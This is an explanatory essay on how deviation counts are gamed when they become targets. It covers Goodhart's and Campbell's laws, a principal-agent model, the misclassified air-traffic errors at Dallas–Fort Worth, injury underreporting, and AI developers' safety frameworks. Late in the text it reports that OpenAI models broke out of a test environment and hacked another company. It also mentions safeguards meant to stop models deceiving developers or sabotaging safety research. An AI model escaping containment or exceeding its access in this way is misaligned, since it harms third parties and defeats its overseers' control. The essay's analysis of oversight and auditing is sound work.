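# How Deviation Counts Are Gamed When Managers Are Judged on Them, and How to Read Them at AI Developers

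## What a deviation count measures and why targets distort it

A deviation count is the number of failures to follow its own rules that an organisation formally recorded over a set period. Banks, airlines and factories have long kept such records, and the companies that build the most capable AI systems have begun to disclose something similar. Boards and regulators read the counts because they cannot watch the work. The counts become less reliable when pay, promotion or a regulator's leniency depends on them, because the people who want them lower can often lower them without changing how anyone works.

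### The terms, at a bank and at an AI developer

Suppose a bank requires a second employee to approve every payment above £50,000, and a clerk releases £60,000 alone. This is a *deviation*, an event in which an organisation did not follow a rule or procedure it had bound itself to. If head office had agreed beforehand to let the branch work with one approver for two days while a supervisor was ill, the payment would have fallen under an *exception*, which is permission requested and granted in advance to depart from a rule for a stated time or purpose. The *deviation count* is the number of deviations formally recorded over a period such as a quarter. If head office promises the branch manager a bonus for staying under ten, ten becomes a *target*, a level of the count on which pay, promotion, contracts, awards or regulatory treatment depend. The manager can reach it by making sure a second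 approver is always on shift. The manager can also reach it by logging the clerk's payment as a "system delay", which is *gaming*, or lowering the count without lowering the number or seriousness of the events.

The same terms fit an AI developer. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a frontier safety framework, a set of published rules for assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable models. The framework required rounds of evaluations (tests for dangerous abilities) at three-month intervals. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed on its *Responsible Scaling Policy* page (2023, updated since) that it had finished the latest round three days late. The company said the extra days improved the tests by letting its teams get better at drawing out what the model could do. The new version of the policy also clarified how to measure the interval and lengthened it to six months.

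The late round was a deviation. If someone with the authority had granted three more days in advance, it would have been an exception. Under the new interval, a round that finishes after three months and three days is neither, so the count falls by one even though the testers did the same thing. Anthropic published the change and its reason, so a reader can allow for it, but a board member who saw only two yearly totals would have no way to do so.

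### The count as the end of a chain

An event reaches the record only after somebody notices it, somebody reports it, somebody decides that it was a deviation, and somebody decides how many entries it should make. As a formula:

**entries = events × share noticed × share reported × share classified as deviations ÷ events per entry**

Each share applies to what remains after the previous step, so the share reported is the percentage of noticed events that people report. For example, a department might have 200 events in a year. Monitoring systems and colleagues catch 60% of them, which leaves 120. Staff report 70% of those, which leaves 84. Reviewers label half of the reports as deviations and file the rest as near misses, data errors or queries. With one entry per event, the record holds 200 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 42 entries.

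Now let the reviewers apply the deviation label to a quarter of the reports instead of half. The record holds 21 entries, and nobody in the department has changed anything about how they work. Several other changes lead to the same 21:

| What changed | Events | Noticed | Reported | Classified | Events per entry | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 200 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1 | 42 |
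| Reviewers choose milder labels | 200 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.25 | 1 | 21 |
| Staff log two events as one | 200 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 2 | 21 |
| Staff settle more matters quietly | 200 | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.5 | 1 | 21 |
| The department monitors less | 200 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1 | 21 |
| People break fewer rules | 100 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1 | 21 |

When a board sets a target, it hopes only for what the bottom row describes. *Reclassification* means recording an event under a label that keeps it out of the count or puts it in a milder grade. *Merging* means logging many events as a single entry. *Informal resolution* means settling a matter by conversation or quick repair so that no formal entry results. *Splitting* means recording one serious event, or one long exception, as several small ones, each below a threshold, which raises the number of entries. For example, if staff enter a £60,000 loss as three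 losses of £20,000, there are three entries instead of one, but if the target covers only losses above £25,000, the manager's count drops from one to zero.

If the shares of events noticed, reported and classified each fall by a fifth, the count drops from 42 to between 21 and 22, though each change is small enough to pass for ordinary variation. A falling count can also hide worsening conduct. If events rise from 200 to 300 and the classification share halves, the record shows about 32 entries, a quarter fewer than before, even though rule-breaking has risen by half. Conversely, if a diligent manager raises the share noticed from 0.6 to 0.9, the count rises from 42 to 63 with no change in conduct.

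The formula uses averages, but people notice an outage that stops all payments far more reliably than a skipped checkbox, so a careful reader applies the formula separately to serious and minor events. It also assumes that every entry is a real deviation, but records also include some entries that are not.

Anthropic's October 2024 disclosure shows how much the last two steps depend on judgement, even where nobody appears to be hiding anything. The company listed four shortfalls from the first year of its policy, including the late round, and judged that all of them posed minimal risk. In one, staff had replaced the placeholder tasks in a test of model autonomy without also updating the policy. The old text was ambiguous and could be read as requiring that update, so whether this was a deviation depends on the reading. In another, "some" of the evaluations were run without basic techniques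 for getting a model's best performance, such as taking the best of several attempts. The disclosure lists this as one item without saying how many evaluations were affected. Four is a fair count of the items, but counting affected evaluations would give a different figure.

Outsiders sometimes dispute whether something counts as a deviation. Google's framework calls for evaluations when a model update materially improves performance. In February 2026 Google shipped an updated "Deep Think" mode of Gemini 3 that scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. According to *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* (2026), a Google spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on the older model, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that the company had run additional safety evaluations. Whether the framework required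 a new evaluation depends on how one reads the word "update", and no independent body exists to settle the point before a model ships. In the 2026 version of its framework, Anthropic promises to "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations" from the safeguards described in its risk reports, but somebody at the company has to decide what is noteworthy.

When checking a count, it makes sense to work backwards along the chain, from the record to the conduct. Labels come first because an outsider can reread the entries and the reports behind them and judge them again. The unit of counting and the thresholds come next, for the same reason. Matters that staff settled informally are harder to check because the evidence lies outside the formal record, in emails, repair logs or customers' complaints. Cuts in monitoring are harder still because an event that nobody noticed may have left no trace,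 so the checker has to ask what the organisation stopped looking at. The last step is to ask whether the remaining change reflects what people did.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The idea that pressure spoils a measure has two classic statements, reached independently in the mid-1970s. The economist Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, presented his at a conference in Sydney in July 1975. The Reserve Bank of Australia, in a bibliography of its conference volumes, identifies the paper as the first to contain Goodhart's law. The text is easiest to find in a reprint, Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*.

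In the early 1970s central banks began setting targets for the money supply to control inflation. Goodhart recalled in a short memoir, *Goodhart's law* (reposted 2018), that each country picked the measure of money that had until then moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. Some of that was unsurprising after an oil shock and a property crash, but the breakdown seemed most extreme for the measures the banks had chosen as targets. This led to Goodhart's law, that an "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control.

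In the department above, the regularity is the ratio of entries to events. That ratio is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.21, so the department logs about 21 of every 100 events. As long as the ratio holds, a fall in entries reflects a proportional fall in events, so the record is still a decent guide, but a target gives people a reason to change the ratio.

Goodhart called the remark a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation and no deep analysis. He added, though the popular versions leave this out, that authorities such as central banks often want to show that they met the targets they set, and may hold back when they see someone manipulating the outcome. A board that has told its shareholders or its regulator that deviations will fall is in the same position, and its own wish for a low number is part of the pressure.

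The best-known wording of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), about the audit of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her example was the upper second-class degree, which distinguishes students less and less well as everyone comes to expect one. Her wording is stronger than Goodhart's, in which a regularity only tends to collapse. The weaker version seems safer for reading deviation counts, because some counts may stay reasonably accurate under pressure. A target is a reason to check the chain behind a count, but it does not show that anyone has tampered with it.

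The psychologist Donald Campbell came to the problem by studying government programmes. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), later published in a journal (Campbell, 1979), he argued that the more decisions depend on a quantitative social indicator, the more pressure there will be to corrupt the indicator, and "the more apt it will be to distort and corrupt the social processes" it monitors. Campbell's law therefore covers harm to the work being measured as well as the loss of information that Goodhart's law describes.

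Of Campbell's examples, police statistics are the closest parallel to deviation counts. Where city governments judged police departments by clearance rates, the proportion of crimes solved, some officers corrupted the indicator by not recording citizens' complaints, or by recording them only after solving the case. This was hard to catch because no independent record of the complaints existed. Worse, the target corrupted the process itself, since a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to many old unsolved burglaries, including, it seems, some he had not committed. Campbell also thought that a well-publicised crackdown on crime under President Nixon mainly affected the figures, as crimes were under-recorded or downgraded to less serious categories. In the terms of the chain, these practices cut the share reported and the share classified.

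Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal, but one of his anecdotes is still a useful warning against relying on procedure alone. People in Chicago trusted the census and suspected the vote, even though voting had elaborate precautions and the census had hardly any. Campbell thought they were right, because jobs, money and power had always depended on votes, while until recently nobody had used the census figures for political decisions.

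### A model of work that is only partly measured

Goodhart and Campbell described a pattern but gave no mechanism precise enough to show when a target does more harm than good. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) supplied one. In its model, an employer (the principal) gives an employee (the agent) more than one task. The leading example is a teacher who teaches both basic skills and higher-order thinking, when a test can measure only the basic skills.

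The employer pays a fixed sum plus a reward for each unit of measured performance. The agent then adds effort to the measured task until one more unit costs as much, in time and trouble, as the reward brings in. On the unmeasured task the agent does only as much as he or she would do willingly, because no reward attaches to it. If the two tasks compete for the same hours, raising the reward pulls effort out of the unmeasured one. Leaving aside random error in the measure and the agent's dislike of risk, which shrink the reward further, the best reward is:

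**reward per unit = B₁ − B₂ × k**

B₁ is the value to the employer of one more unit of the measured task, B₂ is the value of one more unit of the unmeasured task, and k is the amount of the unmeasured task that the agent gives up for each extra unit of the measured one. In the paper, k is C₁₂/C₂₂, a ratio of second derivatives of the agent's cost function. The employer should reward measured work at its own value minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces.

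Suppose, for illustration, that reducing the deviation count is measured and worth 10 per unit, while searching for problems and recording them honestly is unmeasured and worth 8. If each unit of the first task displaces half a unit of the second, the best reward for lowering the count is 10 − 4 = 6. If it displaces 1.25 units, the best reward is zero. At 1.5 units it is minus 2, so the organisation loses by paying for lower counts even though it wants fewer deviations. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that the best reward for a desirable activity can be zero even when the employer can measure that activity perfectly, because the damage happens in the work that nobody measures.

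A second result concerns a homeowner who hires a builder and can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not care and attention to detail. If the job is worthless without care, and each hour spent on one task takes an hour from the other, the best contract of this form pays a fixed wage with no bonus for punctuality. This result assumes that people will do some work without a reward for each piece of it, which economists had not usually assumed. The assumption seems reasonable for staff who chose a career in safety or compliance, though it will not hold everywhere.

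The model is mainly about effort diverted from other tasks, but someone who relabels a deviation is actively manipulating the measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom's framework also allows the agent to influence the measure through activities the employer does not want, and they mention the manipulation of accounting figures. When manipulation wastes resources, the best reward balances that waste against the real work the reward encourages.

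The argument for targets survives in one kind of case. If the two tasks help each other, k is negative and the formula calls for a larger reward. Clear written procedures, for instance, might make mistakes rarer and also easier to spot. So the dispute over any particular target comes down to whether lowering the number and keeping an honest record compete in that workplace. With deviation counts I find it hard to see how they could fail to compete, at least

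 in the recording itself, because every event that a manager honestly enters pushes the number up.

### Why deviation counts are especially exposed

A deviation count usually has no outside check, because the people whose bonuses depend on it also produce it. They see the events, decide what to report, and often choose the label. Most other performance measures involve an outside party who eventually exposes a false figure, such as a customer who doesn't pay for an inflated sale. Relabelling a deviation takes a few minutes and lowers the count by one, as much as preventing a deviation, which may take weeks of retraining.

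Targets for deviation counts are especially easy to game because they reward low numbers. Faking high output requires a false record, which an auditor can find, but a manager can fake a low count by recording nothing. A low count can therefore mean that few deviations happened or that few were recorded. Suppose one department has 50 events a year, notices 80% of them, reports 90% of those and classifies 80% of the reports as deviations. It logs about 29 entries. A second department has 200 events, notices 30%, reports half of those and classifies half of the reports as deviations, so it logs 15. A board that ranks departments by their counts will reward the second, which breaks its rules four times as often, and managers in the first will learn that looking for deviations hurts their ranking. Injury records have the same weakness when bonuses depend on them.

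### Four reasons a count can fall

Gaming is only one of four possible explanations for a lower count. Accusing someone of gaming is serious, so a reader should consider the other three first.

Real improvement changes the events themselves. The bank puts a second approver on every shift, and fewer clerks release payments alone. Evidence of this should appear outside the deviation record, for example in the staff rota and the payment system's logs.

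Honest errors distort the record by accident without changing the events themselves, as when a new reviewer misreads the list of categories or a software fault drops a week of alerts. These errors are unrelated to the target, so over many records they should wrongly exclude some events from the count and wrongly include others. If nearly all the mistakes favour the manager, there is probably another explanation, though a single software fault can also produce a lopsided pattern.

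A legitimate correction of labels lowers the count because the old count was too high. If 6 of the department's 42 entries turn out to be test transactions logged by mistake, 36 is the better figure. A correction is legitimate if the organisation records the reason, applies the new reading to earlier periods as well, and keeps to it even when it raises the count. When the rule itself changes, as with Anthropic's longer testing interval, readers likewise need the old and new counts calculated under the same rule before comparing them.

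Gaming, honest error and legitimate correction look alike in the record, because each changes the count without a change in conduct. Gaming differs in that the target causes it. Motive is hard to prove, but a reader often doesn't need to prove it, because the size of the distortion matters more to a board than the intent behind it.

The explanations can also occur together. Suppose the department cuts its events from 200 to 160 while its reviewers' classification share slips from 0.5 to a little over 0.31 in the same year. The count falls from 42 to 21. Better conduct accounts for about 8 of the 21 missing entries and milder labels for about 13, so a manager who credits the new training programme with the whole improvement is right about only two-fifths of it.

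## Checking how events were classified

Reclassified events usually leave a file. US government investigators reopened an unusually large number of these files at the facility that guides aircraft into and out of Dallas–Fort Worth airport, and their reports show each point where an event can be mislabeled.

### Four labels for two aircraft too close together

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, requires controllers at such a facility to keep aircraft at least 3 miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically, with some exceptions. A controller commits an "operational error" by letting two aircraft come closer than 90% of that minimum, and an "operational deviation" by letting an aircraft stray into a colleague's airspace without coordination. In both cases the facility has failed to follow its own rules, so both belong in its deviation count.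 If the pilot caused the problem, the facility files a "pilot deviation", and if the aircraft turn out to have stayed far enough apart, it files a "non-event". An event can be both a controller's error and a pilot deviation, but one filed only as a pilot deviation or a non-event doesn't count against the facility.

A manager who blamed the pilot for an event also moved it from a category with a target to one without. The FAA graded controllers' errors by how close the aircraft came and set goals for reducing the two worst grades. It neither graded pilot deviations in the air nor had a goal for them, according to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Process for Reporting and Investigating Operational Errors* (2009). The report estimated that a third of the pilot deviations in fiscal year 2007 would have fallen into the two worst grades.

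At Dallas, the operations manager on duty replayed the radar and voice recordings and made the first judgement. If that manager thought a controller or a pilot was at fault, the quality assurance manager and one of the facility's two most senior managers joined the review, and the three classified the event by consensus. If the operations manager thought nothing had happened, only the quality assurance manager had to agree before the file closed, so events that were dismissed entirely got the least review.

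The quality manager was in an awkward position too, because every recommendation to record an error went to the two senior managers who wrote the quality manager's performance evaluation. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Alleged Cover-up of Operational Errors at DFW TRACON* (2008) said these managers had a "vested interest" in a low number of errors.

Pilot deviations went to FAA inspectors outside the Dallas facility, but the inspectors sometimes accepted the facility's account without checking it. If the pilot's airline belonged to a voluntary safety-reporting programme, the inspectors forwarded the form to that programme without reviewing it. When the programme's reviewers found that the pilot had done nothing wrong, they dropped the matter, and nobody sent it back to Dallas to ask whether a controller had made a mistake. An event could therefore be recorded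 against neither the pilot nor a controller, even though each office had followed its usual routine.

### What happened at Dallas–Fort Worth

The trouble began with events that nobody properly investigated. From about 1996, the facility's manager had supervisors ask controllers whether they had kept aircraft far enough apart, and if a controller said yes, the supervisor closed the matter. A written directive in 2000 barred anyone from replaying radar data until someone declared an error. Anne Whiteman, who worked there, complained to government hotlines in 2002. FAA headquarters confirmed two of the three incidents she named but treated each as a separate lapse and missed the practice behind them.

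She tried again in 2004 through the office that handles federal whistleblowers, and this time investigators replayed the recordings. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Alleged Cover-up of Operational Errors at DFW TRACON* (2005) describes 15 suspected errors from May and June 2004 that supervisors had dismissed. Five of them were real. The facility had declared 2 errors in nearly six months. After a new manager ordered supervisors to replay the data for every suspected error, it declared 36 in the next six months.

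The FAA replaced the quality manager and promised two years of unannounced visits, but the last one was in June 2005. After that, headquarters staff reviewed random samples of radar data remotely, from Washington and Boston, and had the facility complete a self-assessment worksheet. The facility reported "100% compliance" with the process for investigating errors. Nobody at headquarters tried to verify this, yet the safety office told the Inspector General that Dallas was investigating and reporting its errors properly. In March 2007 an FAA team audited the facility and called its process for reviewing incidents "commendable".

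Whiteman and a colleague, who stayed anonymous, had reported that managers were now investigating events but misclassifying them. The investigators reviewed the recordings and found 62 misclassified events between November 2005 and July 2007, comprising 52 operational errors and 10 operational deviations. Managers had filed 39 as pilot deviations and 23 as non-events. Fifteen of the 52 errors belonged in the two most serious grades. The 2004 reforms had fixed the investigation of suspected errors, but the distortion then appeared in how events were classified.

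Some classifications depended on which evidence the manager chose. Three radar sensors covered the area, and their readings of the same event could differ by up to 300 feet. Managers often used a sensor that showed enough separation instead of the one feeding the controller's screen. Suppose the controller's screen showed two aircraft 800 feet apart vertically and another sensor put them at 1,050. The event would count as an error under the first reading but not the second, and a reviewer who saw only the reading in the file would have no reason to doubt it. A reviewer can check for this by asking which source the rules prescribe and whether the manager chose the source before or after seeing the result. Managers also closed cases on the basis that controllers and pilots had coordinated before the aircraft came too close, although recordings showed they had coordinated afterwards.

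Simple arithmetic shows that other events were misclassified. In February 2006, a controller told one pilot to stay at 2,500 feet and released another aircraft to take off and climb to 2,000. The aircraft came within 100 feet of each other vertically and just under a mile horizontally. Managers classified the event as a pilot deviation, but even if both pilots had obeyed perfectly, they would have been 500 feet apart vertically, where the rules required 1,000.

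The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General found compelling evidence that managers had mislabelled events on purpose. The assistant manager and an operations manager told investigators they saw it as their job to find a way to avoid blaming the controller, though they said they meant within the rules. The managers had ignored regional FAA staff who pointed out that some of the supposed pilot deviations were obvious controller errors.

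The investigators could not establish a motive and found no evidence that pay contributed. Annual raises under the FAA's performance scheme depended on the whole agency meeting at least 27 of 30 targets, only one of which concerned operational errors, and Dallas was one of more than 125 such facilities. They also found no sign that senior leaders had asked for lower numbers. In 2005 they had similarly dismissed a local time-off scheme as the explanation. It gave controllers four hours off if the facility went 90 days without an error, but they had earned this once before the region dropped the scheme, and the practice of not checking was already years old.

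The low count brought the facility some credit. In August 2007 an FAA vice-president gave its manager an award for the region's large facility of the year, knowing the investigation was under way. The number of operational errors was one of the criteria, so the Inspector General asked the FAA to reconsider the award. But an award given after the events is weak evidence of why anyone mislabelled them. Dallas clearly reclassified events, but it is much less certain that a target led it to do so. An auditor who stopped after finding no bonus would have missed all 62 events.

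Investigators did not include another 11 errors in the 62 because they involved a dispute about the rule itself. The assistant manager had authorised a procedure for landing aircraft on parallel runways that let them come too close while turning. The manager said the rules allowed it, but FAA experts said it clearly broke them. Controllers who relied on the manager's advice had no reason to report these events, so they were left out of the count.

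### Drawing an audit sample

An *audit sample* is a set of records drawn at random from the full file. An independent, qualified reviewer classifies each record again from the raw recordings or logs, preferably without seeing the original label. The share of labels the reviewer overturns is an estimate of the error rate for the whole file.

The auditor's sample has to include events filed under labels that fall outside the count. The 62 missing events at Dallas were filed that way, so a sample of only the declared operational errors might have found every record accurate. The sample should also include events inside the count, to catch mistakes in the other direction. The Dallas investigators re-examined only pilot deviations and non-events, so we can't tell from their figures how often managers blamed a controller who was innocent.

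For March to mid-July 2007 they compared the facility with others like it. At Dallas, 8 of 32 pilot deviations should have been controller errors. Elsewhere in the country the figure was 14 of 533. The Dallas rate is 25%, but 32 is a small number, and the same labelling habits might have produced 5 mistakes or 11 in another few months. A 95% interval gives the range of underlying rates that fit the data reasonably well. A good formula for small samples, known as the Wilson interval, is:

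**(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)**

Here p is the rate in the sample, n is the number of records and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For Dallas, p is 0.25 and n is 32, so the formula gives (0.310 ± 0.162) ÷ 1.12, or about 13% to 42%.

| Where | Pilot deviations | Should have been controller errors | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas–Fort Worth | 32 | 8 | 25% | 13% to 42% |
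| Similar facilities elsewhere | 533 | 14 | 2.6% | 1.6% to 4.4% |

The bottom of the Dallas range is three times the top of the other one, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. If 32 of the 565 reports were assigned to Dallas at random, it would get between one and two of the 22 mislabelled reports on average, and eight or more only about 8 times in a million. Complaints drew the investigators to Dallas, and the worst of many facilities will look bad even if only by chance. But even across 125 facilities, chance would produce a result this extreme in only about one search in a thousand.

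Chance doesn't explain the gap, but differences in how the investigators checked might. At Dallas they checked radar and voice recordings for every pilot deviation. Elsewhere they read all the reports but checked only a sample of the recordings, so they probably missed some mislabelled reports. They would have had to miss a great many to account for the whole gap. A rate of 25% elsewhere would mean about 133 mislabelled reports, and the investigators found 14.

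The national audit that followed was a better test. Its auditors picked 13 facilities at random and drew a statistical sample of 166 pilot deviations, all involving aircraft that came too close together. One, in Chicago, should have been classified as an operational error. The auditors also chose 206 other events by judgement, mostly incidents that facilities had investigated and closed, and found 2 misclassified, both minor. In total, 3 of the 372 events were misclassified, and the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General concluded that the problem at Dallas was not systemic. From the statistical sample, it projected that between 1 and 7 controller errors had been recorded as pilot deviations across the rest of the country in fiscal year 2007.

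The two comparisons are hard to reconcile. The 2008 report found 14 such mistakes in four and a half months, at least twice what the audit projected for that whole fiscal year. Its 533 pilot deviations also exceed the 484 with a loss of separation that the audit counted for the full year. Perhaps the 533 include pilot deviations in which no aircraft came too close. Those could hardly have been hidden separation errors, and including them would make the other facilities look better than they were. It is safer to compare only events with a loss of separation. On that basis, Dallas still mislabelled a far larger share, with 37 of 129 over a year and a half, against 1 of 166 in the audit, or 1 of 69 without the centres that handle high-altitude traffic.

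The audit was much less informative about any single facility. If a sample of n records contains no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/n), at 95% confidence. The auditors found no mistakes in 11 pilot deviations from the Atlanta terminal facility, so the true rate there could be as high as 24%, almost the rate at Dallas. For Southern California, with 31 clean records, the limit is about 9%. To show with the same confidence that a department's error rate is below 5%, a board needs about 60 clean records from that department, however large the company-wide sample is.

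Auditing a sample of events also depends on the raw evidence still being available. Terminal facilities generally kept radar data for 45 days, and in four cases the national auditors could not determine whether the controller had contributed to the event because they had no radar replay. Anyone planning a yearly audit of labels should first find out how long the organisation keeps its logs.

After Dallas, the FAA planned to take the job of classifying events away from facility managers and give it to quality staff who report to a separate safety office. This deals with the quality manager's conflict of interest more directly than an audit can, because the person who first classifies an event no longer benefits from a low count.

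### Matching the record against an insurer's

When outsiders can't replay an event, they can sometimes find another organisation's record of it. For *How Does Selective Reporting Distort Understanding of Workplace Injuries?* (2021), Geddert, Dekker and Rae took the state insurer's 2018 and 2019 claims for an Australian company that drills and services gas wells, and looked for each injury in the company's own incident system.

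The final count was 53 injuries, 52 of which the insurer had accepted as work-related. The company had classed 10 of the 53 as "recordable", the category counted in its safety statistics. It had classed 21 as first aid, 21 as not work-related and 1 as a near miss. One of the 10 recordable injuries had no insurance claim, so the company had classed 9 of the 52 accepted claims, or 17%, as recordable.

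Differing definitions could explain much of this. The company followed the US definition, which covers injuries that need medical treatment beyond first aid or cause lost working time. The insurer also accepts injuries without a single identifiable cause, such as a back injury from months of lifting, while the company tended to ask whether its operations had directly caused the harm. If the company was right about all 21 injuries that it called not work-related, and if the 11 first-aid cases with claims of A$1,000 or less involved only a check by a doctor, which the US rules don't count as treatment, then definitions would account for 32 of the 43 missing injuries, about three-quarters of the gap. The company recorded 10 of the remaining 21 injuries. The 11 it didn't record are harder to excuse, because they include ten "first aid" cases that cost the insurer more than A$1,000 each, one of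 them more than A$50,000.

The true share is probably smaller. Geddert and colleagues think every accepted claim met the US definition, in which case definitions would not legitimately explain any of the gap. Of the 12 injuries that cost more than A$10,000, the company had labelled 8 as not work-related. A board relying on the count would want to know that the definition left out most of the costliest injuries, even if that definition could be defended.

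The labels also gave a skewed picture of how people got hurt. The company labelled 57% of pinch and crush injuries as recordable, but only 5% of injuries from exertion. A crushed finger has an obvious time, place and cause, while the details of a strained back are easier to dispute, and the company left most of the disputable cases out of the count. Its risk ratings didn't correct for this, because they agreed closely with the recordable label and hardly at all with what the injuries eventually cost. A reviewer who checked the label against the rating would have found a reassuring match, but only between two judgements the company had made at about the same time.

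Geddert and colleagues doubt that the company was hiding injuries, because earlier studies also found that companies record only about a fifth of injuries, and it seems unlikely that every industry conceals them at the same rate. They suspect that using recordable injuries as a performance measure has gradually narrowed what people in the industry mean by "work-related" and "first aid". If so, the target distorted the count without anyone deciding to cheat. The evidence comes from one company and 53 injuries, and the first author is affiliated with the company, but the method is cheap and any employer with an outside insurer could repeat it.

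### Who interprets the rules at an AI developer

How an event is classified at an AI developer often depends on who interprets the company's framework. Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, a Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant decisions about developing and releasing models. The same officer makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application" and receives and handles reports that the company may have broken the policy.

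These duties can conflict. Suppose the officer approves a release after deciding that a certain safeguard isn't required, and an engineer then reports that the safeguard is missing. If the report goes to the officer, they have to judge whether their own earlier decision was correct, and even an honest officer may find the same reasoning persuasive again. Classifying the event as "not a deviation" would then keep it out of the count of confirmed breaches, much as the label "non-event" did at Dallas.

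Anthropic has some safeguards on the role. Staff can choose who receives a report, and the choices must include at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If the report concerns the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. About once a year, an outside party reviews whether the company followed the policy's main procedural commitments.

This is a better arrangement than the one at Dallas, where the quality manager answered to the people whose labels needed checking. But the policy leaves its interpretation to the officer, so the executive who receives a report may still have to ask the officer what the policy means. The outside review covers procedure and explicitly excludes substantive outcomes, so a reviewer could confirm that Anthropic investigated and documented a report without judging whether "not a deviation" was the right answer. An audit sample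 would fill this gap if it included reports that Anthropic judged unfounded and if the reviewer decided what the policy meant before seeing the officer's interpretation.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first model the company treated as "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the equivalent of Anthropic's policy. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said this rating required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, for example by deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. California's SB 53, in force since January, requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so the rating had legal consequences. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI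 safety law* that fines could reach millions of dollars.

OpenAI replied that no deviation had occurred. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, called the framework's wording "ambiguous". The company said it had meant to require the safeguards only for high cyber capability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It had no evidence that the model had that ability. A spokesperson told Nolan that indirect tests and the judgement of internal experts, including the company's Safety Advisory Group, supported this. The spokesperson also said OpenAI was confident it had complied with the law.

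Critics rejected both parts of the defence. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not show the model lacked autonomy, and that a company that finds its own rule unclear should clarify it before release. California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the ambiguity itself and for rating the model "High" as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model reached that level. A company trying to avoid the safeguards could have rated it lower. OpenAI was also monitoring its internal use of the model, though it acknowledged that this monitoring was not enough for a formal safeguards report for internal use.

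OpenAI reads the rule as requiring the safeguards only once a model reaches a threshold for long-range autonomy. But it acknowledged that it had no robust test or threshold for that capability, and *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists it among those still under research. The safety report mentions that US government testers saw the model keep making progress on hard cybersecurity tasks for tens of hours. Whether that amounts to long-range autonomy depends on a definition that OpenAI had yet to settle. OpenAI may well have intended this reading all along, but it published the clarification in the same document as the release, when one reading made the release a deviation and the other did not. The interpretation would be more credible if OpenAI had written it down before anyone knew which model it would excuse.

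Without settling the argument, a reader can list the release as disputed and give the total both ways, as one deviation if the "High" rating alone triggers the safeguards and as none if autonomy is also required. The 11 parallel-runway errors at Dallas could have been reported the same way if anyone had known about them at the time.

The argument resumed in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, one of them unreleased, had broken out of a test environment and hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* that the models had apparently worked on their own for days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, asked where the safeguards were now that OpenAI could no longer argue that its models lacked autonomy. He and others thought the incident met the framework's "Critical"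 threshold, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Johnston conceded that the wording left room for doubt, because the threshold refers to flaws "of all severity levels" and those used in the attack might not qualify. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the threshold but said it would publish a technical report after its review.

eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that by August OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework. Clearer wording would make future labels easier to check, but it can't show whether the earlier ones were correct.

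## Checking what counts as one deviation and where the line is drawn

A deviation total can be misleading even if an auditor has confirmed every label in the record, because the total also depends on how many events make one entry and how serious an event must be to count. Organisations usually set these rules in a procedure manual, so auditing a sample of individual files may not reveal them.

Suppose a bank requires a senior manager to approve any exception that lasts 14 days or more, and a branch needs to run with a single payment approver for 40 days. The branch requests three consecutive exceptions of 13 days each and a fourth for the last day. The record then shows four short exceptions instead of one long one, and none of them went to a senior manager. If the branch's target covers only long exceptions, its count has fallen from one to zero.

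Merging deviations into one entry lowers the total. If a clerk releases 30 payments without a second approver during March and the branch logs them as "approval problem, March", the count is one. This may be reasonable. If the payment system had stopped asking for a second approver, for example, investigating the same fault 30 times would waste time. But unless the branch writes the number 30 in the entry, it looks the same as an entry for a single payment.

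Someone who can move the threshold can lower the count without changing any entries. Suppose payments over £50,000 need a second approver, and 12 a quarter go out with only one. Nine of those are for less than £75,000, so if head office raises the limit to £75,000, the count falls from 12 to 3 while the clerks carry on as before. The old limit may have been too low, but conduct hasn't changed, because applying the same limit to both quarters gives the same count in each (12 under the old limit, 3 under the new one).

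An auditor can also undo splitting if the record has dates, by joining entries that concern the same rule and team and follow each other within, say, a week. It's important to choose that gap before looking at the entries, because a longer gap will nearly always join more of them.

### Looking for a pile-up under the limit

When there are hundreds of entries, it helps to focus on those just below the line. People who want to stay under a limit rarely go far under it, so cases pile up just below it and thin out just above it, a pattern economists call *bunching*.

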